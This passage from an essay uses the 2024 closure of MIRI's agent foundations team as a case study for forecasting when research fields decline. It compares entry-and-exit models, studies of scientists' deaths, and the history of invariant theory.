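Forum readers did better, although none named the agent foundations team. Below the October 2023 announcement, one was disappointed that MIRI lacked "significant technical momentum" and hoped that other organisations would take over its work. This fairly describes what happened eight months later. After the January 2024 post, another reader wondered whether staff whom MIRI had recruited for technical skill could adapt to policy and outreach; the agent foundations researchers ended up leaving. Both readers identified the right pressure, but neither gave a probability or a date.

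By 2023, some readers were saying more bluntly that MIRI had given up on technical research. MIRI employees replied that this was false. One wrote that agent foundations work had "stuttered a bit" as the team went remote and its membership changed, but had never stopped. The employees were right about 2023, though the critics' claim was closer to the truth by 2024. How much credit the critics deserve depends on whether they were describing the present or predicting the future, which most people who make this kind of claim don't specify.

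MIRI's statements about itself were no better as forecasts. It expected its alignment programmes to continue, but the best-known one left MIRI within six months. In April 2024 it also said it might hold a formal fundraiser at the end of the year, but in December it explained why it had not needed one.

One reader responded to the departure with "I'm surprised!", but mainly because MIRI had refused to act as the team's fiscal sponsor. The closure itself seemed easy to understand in hindsight.

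### Choosing the signals afterwards

That ease is a reason for suspicion. Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, covers MIRI's years since 2020 under the heading "Strategic Collapse and Pivot". It reports that MIRI had announced a reduced emphasis on technical research by 2021, but MIRI did so in October 2023. The earlier date would lengthen that signal's lead time from under nine months to at least thirty. The wiki also reports almost no new publications by MIRI's core researchers between 2018 and 2022, although MIRI had listed more than a dozen public write-ups by its researchers and associates for 2020 alone. Each error makes the decline look longer and smoother than it did to people at the time.

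Careful dating does not remove the problem, because the scorecard's signals were themselves selected. Someone who knows that a team closed will search its history for bad news and usually find some. Suppose there are ten independent indicators, and each has the 40% chance of pointing down in an agenda that survives. Such an agenda will show four bad signs on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.6^10, or more than 99%. Geoffrey Moore avoided this problem by testing his business-cycle indicators on fresh data. The scorecard's signals can't be tested this way on MIRI's team, which closed only once.

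MIRI is a clear counterexample to the claim that research teams close only when money runs out, or only after their members stop publishing. But a single case is not enough to estimate the percentages in the Bayesian example, or to show that a sponsor's public pessimism usually comes before a closure.

A fairer test would start with groups that are still working and choose the signals and the deadline in advance. There were already two warning signs in 2026. Demski was seeking money for 2027, and Kosoy's laboratory had raised nothing from its appeal to hire a third researcher. A forecaster could write down today what each sign implies about the end of 2028, do the same for groups with no bad news, and later count both the correct warnings and the false alarms.

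## How signals of decline differ from signals of growth

People who study how science develops have mostly measured growth. If decline is growth in reverse, the same measures will work for forecasting both, and a field that grew when authors and money arrived will shrink when they stop arriving. In *The power of a good idea*, a set of slides on forecasting science, Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues treat growth and decline together when they ask "when is a field opening or closing?"

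The other position is that fields grow and shrink in different ways. Growth spreads through contact, as researchers persuade colleagues and train students. Decline can happen when, for example, a training programme stops taking newcomers, researchers find other jobs, or a single decision by a sponsor ends a team. On this view, a count of new authors could look healthy until an employer closes, so a forecaster needs other measures as well.

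### A model of entry and exit

A simple equation shows what is at stake. Over a year,

change in researchers = entry − exit − closures

Suppose a field has 30 researchers. Each year three people enter and 10% leave, so the number stays steady. If people stop entering, about 22 researchers remain after three years (30 × 0.9³). If people keep entering but an organization that employs ten of the researchers closes, and all ten leave the field, the number falls to 20 at once. The table adds a case in which the yearly exit rate doubles to 20%.

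| Event | At once | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry stops | 30 | 27 | 22 | 10 |
| Exit rate doubles | 30 | 27 | 23 | 17 |
| Employer of ten closes | 20 | 21 | 23 | 27 |

After three years, the three headcounts are almost the same, but the subject that lost an employer is recovering, while the one without newcomers is shrinking toward ten researchers. Someone who counted researchers only in the third year could not tell the subjects apart.

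Each event has different warning signs. Blocked entry would show up as falling numbers of trainees and first-time authors. The number of trainees would fall first, because people start training years before they publish. For exits, a forecaster could look for grants about to run out and established authors who have stopped publishing. Neither would help much in predicting a closure, which depends on what the sponsor thinks. For that, the sponsor's stated priorities are useful, as is the fraction of researchers who share one employer. That fraction, a third in the example, shows how large the loss could be but not when it would happen.

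The closure row assumes that everyone who loses a post also leaves the subject. Of the four former MIRI researchers whose careers are known, only one has clearly stopped working on it. If one in four of the ten who lost posts left the subject, 27 or 28 researchers would remain, and a headcount would barely show the closure.

Sudden decisions can cause growth as well as decline. OpenAI created its Superalignment team by a single decision, and Coefficient Giving made its $160 million grant to Timaeus and Resolution the same way. Defenders of the symmetric view can account for this by adding a term for openings. But the field can still lose trained researchers faster than it can gain them. A closure can remove ten in a day, while a new employer has to hire people who already work on the subject, which adds nobody to the total, or wait for newcomers to learn it.

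### Ideas as infections

Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, model that wait explicitly. They borrow a model from epidemiology and sort people into four groups: those who might take up an idea, those who have met it but not yet published on it, those who are publishing on it, and those who have stopped. If *E* is the number of people in apprenticeship and *I* the number of active authors, then, leaving out a term that was close to zero in most of their cases,

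d*I*/d*t* = κ*E* − γ*I*

On average, an apprenticeship lasts 1/κ and an author stays active for 1/γ. People become apprentices through contact with active authors, at a rate that depends on a contact parameter, β. The ratio β/γ is the number of people one author recruits when nearly everyone else is still open to the idea.

The same equation describes growth and decline, since the number of active authors rises when more people finish an apprenticeship than stop publishing and falls when fewer do. Bettencourt and colleagues found that the model fitted six fields very well: cosmological inflation, cosmic strings, prions, H5N1 bird flu, carbon nanotubes and quantum computing. Apprenticeships lasted between 1.4 and 5 years, and authors stayed active for between about six months and ten years.

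These fits are strong evidence about growth but almost none about decline, because the data were cumulative counts of authors. Someone who published once in 1985 is still counted, so if every author in a field quit, the curve would flatten but not fall. The rate at which researchers leave is therefore inferred from the shape of a growth curve. The model also has no term for an employer closing. This hardly matters in a field with thousands of authors at many universities, but in a subject with 30 researchers, one employer may account for a third of them.

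Bettencourt and colleagues also propose a measure of a field's health, based on how the number of new papers each year varies with the number of new authors:

new papers = *C* × (new authors)^α

Doubling the number of new authors multiplies the number of papers by 2.5 when the exponent α is 1.32, their figure for carbon nanotubes, but by only 1.7 when α is 0.78, their figure for prions. They write that an exponent below 1 typically signals "a dying subject matter", in which each new paper takes more people.

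In their own cases, the exponent would have given one plausible warning of decline, one false alarm and one miss. Prion research had a low exponent, which fits its loss of funding and slowing growth by the late 1990s. H5N1 research also had an exponent below 1, at 0.87, but it was young and growing fast with no sign of levelling off. Cosmic strings had a healthy exponent of 1.13, although astronomical measurements had started to favour the rival theory of inflation and fewer new authors were arriving each year. This miss is a mild one, since the field still gained hundreds of new authors a year.

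### Signs that come before growth

Other research looks for signs that a new topic is about to emerge. In *How are topics born?*, Salatino, Osborne and Motta (2017) studied the research areas that new topics came from. The pace of collaboration between these "parent" areas increased significantly before a new topic emerged, and the areas tended to be ones that had previously been weakly connected.

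*Early Detection of Research Trends* (2019), a doctoral thesis that Osborne and Motta supervised, develops this finding into a forecasting method called Augur. Augur searches for clusters of existing topics whose relationships are changing in the way that tends to accompany the appearance of a new topic. On a test set of 1,408 topics that first appeared between 2000 and 2011, it beat four other methods in precision (how many of its predictions were right) and recall (how many of the new topics it found).

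A drop in collaboration between a topic's parent areas does not necessarily mean the topic is about to fade, even if a rise in collaboration reliably comes before growth. Early work on a topic between logic and decision theory may need a logician and a decision theorist to write together, but a later generation can learn both subjects and write alone. The parent areas then collaborate less because the topic has produced its own specialists.

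Collaboration networks have a similar problem, because they can break up far faster than they form. Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur, in *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, mapped who wrote with whom in eight fields from their beginnings to maturity, and found that small, disconnected groups of co-authors join into a much larger network as a field develops. If ten researchers have each written only with an eleventh, connecting them took ten collaborations, but the eleventh's departure leaves none of them linked to one another. Agent foundations faces this risk because five people wrote up to 45% of the articles in the cluster that Kirchner and colleagues mapped in 2022.

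### One measure for both directions

The best evidence for the symmetric view comes from the wording of scientific abstracts. In *Predicting the Rise and Fall of Scientific Topics*, Prabhakaran, Hamilton and colleagues (2016) asked whether the role a topic plays in papers predicts its future. For example, a paper on schizophrenia might mention an animal model as its method and stem cells as its objective. They trained a program on 83,559 abstracts whose authors had labelled the parts, and it identified the role of new sentences with about 87% accuracy. They then applied it to 2.4 million abstracts from 1991 to 2010 in biochemistry, applied physics, physical chemistry and neuroscience, with 500 topics in each field.

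Prabhakaran and colleagues used a topic's roles in the first five years to classify it as growing or declining, and were right 72.1% of the time, compared with 56.1% for always guessing the more common direction. Topics that authors mostly presented as results tended to decline, while topics that served as data or methods tended to grow. They suggest that a topic producing many results is already at its peak, whereas a method still has new uses ahead of it.

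Two features of the study's design limit its use for forecasting. It measured popularity as the fraction of a field's articles that mention a topic, so some "declining" topics may have appeared in a growing number of articles while losing share. The test also included only topics that clearly rose or fell. In physical chemistry, 127 topics fell, 44 rose and 329 stayed about the same. The 72.1% does not apply to topics that stayed about the same, and a forecaster does not know whether a current topic is one of them.

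For agent foundations, the encouraging sign would be papers in neighbouring fields that use its ideas as tools. The MIRI employee praised the former team's ideas by saying that many had become basic to discussions of agency. That is closer to serving as background, which Prabhakaran and colleagues found to be a mildly bad sign for a topic's future share. But the fields they studied are mostly experimental, and the pattern may not hold for a subject whose papers consist of definitions and theorems.

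### What happens when a leading scientist dies

A sudden loss is a more direct test of the view that decline works differently. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, followed 3,076 life-science subfields in which one of 452 eminent scientists had been active shortly before dying. They compared these with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists had lived. An algorithm defined each subfield by the content of its articles, so a researcher could belong to one without having worked with its eminent scientist.

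Publications by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group, and publications by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Because collaborators had written only about 11% of the articles, overall output rose by an estimated 5.2%, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Grants from the US National Institutes of Health followed a similar pattern.

The rise is relative, because in the raw averages activity in both groups of subfields peaked about two years before the death and then declined. The outsiders therefore slowed a decline that was already under way. Their articles drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

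After a star's death, output falls among the people closest to the star, as the symmetric view would predict, but a forecaster who followed only those people would have wrongly predicted the subfield's decline. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars had used their control of money or journals to keep outsiders away. They think the prospect of challenging a leading figure was enough to deter outsiders. After the death, fewer outsiders entered subfields where the remaining collaborators were tightly knit or had influence over funding and publication.

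MIRI's team and the groups that have appeared since 2024 do not closely match the star and the outsiders in Azoulay and colleagues' study. At least seven of the twelve people with identifiable roles in the subject were already doing such work before the team closed, and there is no evidence that the team had been deterring anyone. Unlike the stars in the study, the team's former members are alive, and at least two of them still work on the subject. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to fields organised differently, such as pure mathematics, where research teams are very small. American medical schools employed more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, so a subfield there has many potential entrants, while agent foundations has far fewer people in related fields who could take over.

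### Did invariant theory die?

Charles Fisher described a well-known case in mathematics, the end of invariant theory, in *The death of a mathematical theory* (1966) and *The Last Invariant Theorists* (1967).

An invariant is a quantity that stays the same under a change of variables. One invariant of *ax*² + 2*bxy* + *cy*² is *b*² − *ac*. For *x*² + 2*xy* + 3*y*², it equals 1 − 3 = −2. Replacing *x* with *x* + *y* gives *x*² + 4*xy* + 6*y*², for which it equals 4 − 6 = −2 again. Some changes of variables multiply the quantity by a factor that depends only on the change. Mathematicians wanted to find all the invariants of more complicated expressions, and above all a small set from which they could build the rest.

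Invariant theory was among the most active fields of mathematics in the second half of the nineteenth century, according to Encyclopaedia Italiana's *Invariant Theory* (2003). In 1868 Paul Gordan proved by laborious calculation that, for expressions in two variables, a finite set of invariants is always enough to generate all the others. David Hilbert extended the result to any number of variables in papers published between 1888 and 1890. His first proof showed that a finite set must exist but not how to find it, which troubled Gordan. In 1893 Hilbert gave a more constructive proof, declared that he had completed the field's major tasks, and stopped working on it. The numbers of researchers and papers had fallen considerably by the turn of the century.

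In *The Last Invariant Theorists*, Fisher writes that scientists usually assume good work attracts attention by its own merit. They notice that they also need "an audience and a generation of successors" only in rising, falling or embattled specialities. He adds that professorships in mathematics often pass to people with quite different interests, more so than in physics. New researchers can therefore stop entering a speciality without anyone deciding that they should, because a professor retires, the next one works on something else, and the students follow. In the model, the count falls slowly at first and ends lowest in the row where entry stops.

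But invariant theory may not have died. A hostile reviewer of *The death of a mathematical theory* complained that Fisher never compared invariant theory with other old theories, many of which had become parts of newer ones. Essential parts of invariant theory had moved into other disciplines in the same way. *What is invariant theory, really?* (Rota, 2001) names Lie theory, algebraic geometry, differential algebra and algebraic combinatorics as fields that grew out of it. Kung and Rota (1984) wrote that the theory, "pronounced dead at the turn of the century", was back at the forefront of mathematics.

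Work under the old name never stopped completely. Some specialists thought Hilbert had opened new directions, and he included a question about invariants in his list of 23 problems in 1900. Encyclopaedia Italiana reports that few people seem to have attempted it until the 1950s, when the answer turned out to be negative.

The number of people who called themselves invariant theorists fell sharply, while the number using their ideas may have risen. Agent foundations could go the same way if its problems move into learning theory or economics, and a survey that searched for the field's name would then wrongly suggest that the work had ended. Hilbert left invariant theory because he thought he had finished the main work, whereas MIRI's leaders left agent foundations because they thought theirs would not be finished in time. A count of active researchers would not show this difference.

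### Are declines quieter?

One proposed difference is that people announce growth but keep quiet about decline. A new group advertises because it needs applicants, as Iliad, AFFINE and AIXI Labs have done, while someone who gives up on a subject gains nothing by announcing it.

However, growth often begins quietly. Salatino and colleagues studied topics that did not yet exist when the first signs of them appeared, and quantum computing grew very slowly for more than twenty years before it took off in the late 1980s. Some endings are also very public, as when a speaker read out Hilbert's verdict on invariant theory at an international congress in Chicago.

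MIRI was more open about decline than about growth, which reverses the proposed order. When it began the 2017 directions, it said in its newsletter only that research priorities had "shifted somewhat". When that programme failed, MIRI published a frank account, and it later announced the agent foundations team's departure in advance.

The asymmetry holds up better for entry and exit. Nobody announced in 2023 that fewer MATS mentors were working on agent foundations, and outsiders could find out only by comparing lists of mentors. No group publishes the names of people who considered the subject and chose another. The agent foundations record therefore supports the narrower claim that employers tend to announce closures because they have to explain them, but gradual departures and a lack of newcomers tend to go unannounced. A forecaster can partly correct for this by keeping a fixed list of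 researchers and checking each year what each of them is doing.

### Reserves, contracts and apprenticeships

Financial reserves, multi-year grants and multi-year employment contracts delay decline. MIRI's reserves at the end of 2023 would have covered its deficit for almost four years. Demski's grants for 2025 and 2026 kept him in the field after he lost his post. Decline therefore seems to take longer to show than growth.

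But growth also has delays. Bettencourt and colleagues estimated apprenticeships of 1.4 to 5 years, which is about as long as MIRI's reserves would have lasted. The anonymous donor who gave MIRI $15.6 million in 2021 also restricted how much it could spend each year, which protected the institute from a sudden fall in income but limited any sudden expansion. Growth is quicker when trained people are already available. Carbon nanotube research, an exception in the data, began with about 500 people already in apprenticeship, by the model's estimate, because many scientists were working on similar forms of carbon.

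The agent foundations record shows a delay, but it does not show that decline takes longer to appear than growth. Growth and decline differ in how the delay ends. A growing subject gains researchers gradually because apprentices finish one at a time. A sponsor can use reserves to keep a team for years and then end every post on the same date, as MIRI did. Because the reserves keep the headcount steady until then, the end looks more sudden.

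### Can a subject be relearned from its papers?

The remaining proposal is that a field recovers more slowly than it declines because it can lose tacit knowledge, the part of a skill that people pass on by working together and seldom write down. This includes knowing which definitions have already failed. If the researchers who know this leave, their successors will repeat the failures.

Invariant theory offers some support. In 1882 James Joseph Sylvester defined perpetuants, basic invariants that stay basic however complicated the expressions become. In *Perpetuants*, Kraft and Procesi (2018) write that the word had hardly appeared in a mathematical paper for 70 years. They learned it from Gian-Carlo Rota. Before they could make progress, they had to translate a proof from 1890 into modern language, including an object they call mysterious.

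Their success is also the best argument against the proposal. They recovered the idea from old papers, long after the last specialists had died, and produced an explicit set of basic perpetuants, which as far as they knew was new. They also revived part of the symbolic method, a shorthand for computing invariants. The hostile reviewer of Fisher's paper had called this method the one part of the theory that truly died, but imagined that a genius might some day find new uses for it. Kung and Rota point out that modern algebra developed while the theory as a whole was out of favor, and gave later mathematicians better tools. Losing a tradition may even help if newcomers bring ideas from elsewhere, as the outsiders in the life sciences did.

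A slow recovery is also weak evidence that anyone has lost knowledge. In the model, a subject that loses ten of its 30 researchers in a day and still gains three newcomers a year takes about seven years to replace five of them, even if every newcomer is as good as the people who left. If newcomers arrive only through contact with existing researchers, as in an epidemic, the number stays at 20. Thirty researchers attracted three newcomers a year, so 20 attract two, and two also leave each year.

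The proposal remains untested for MIRI's agent foundations team, because most of the people whose careers are known are still working and some are teaching. The partial recovery since 2024 has relied on them. Demski and Kosoy mentored at AFFINE's seminar, so participants could ask them directly about approaches that had failed.

The 2017 directions are a more likely example of permanent loss. MIRI kept most of the results private, and some of the staff left. Kraft and Procesi had a published proof to start from, but anyone outside MIRI who wanted to revive the 2017 directions would have to rediscover most of the work, including the mistakes.
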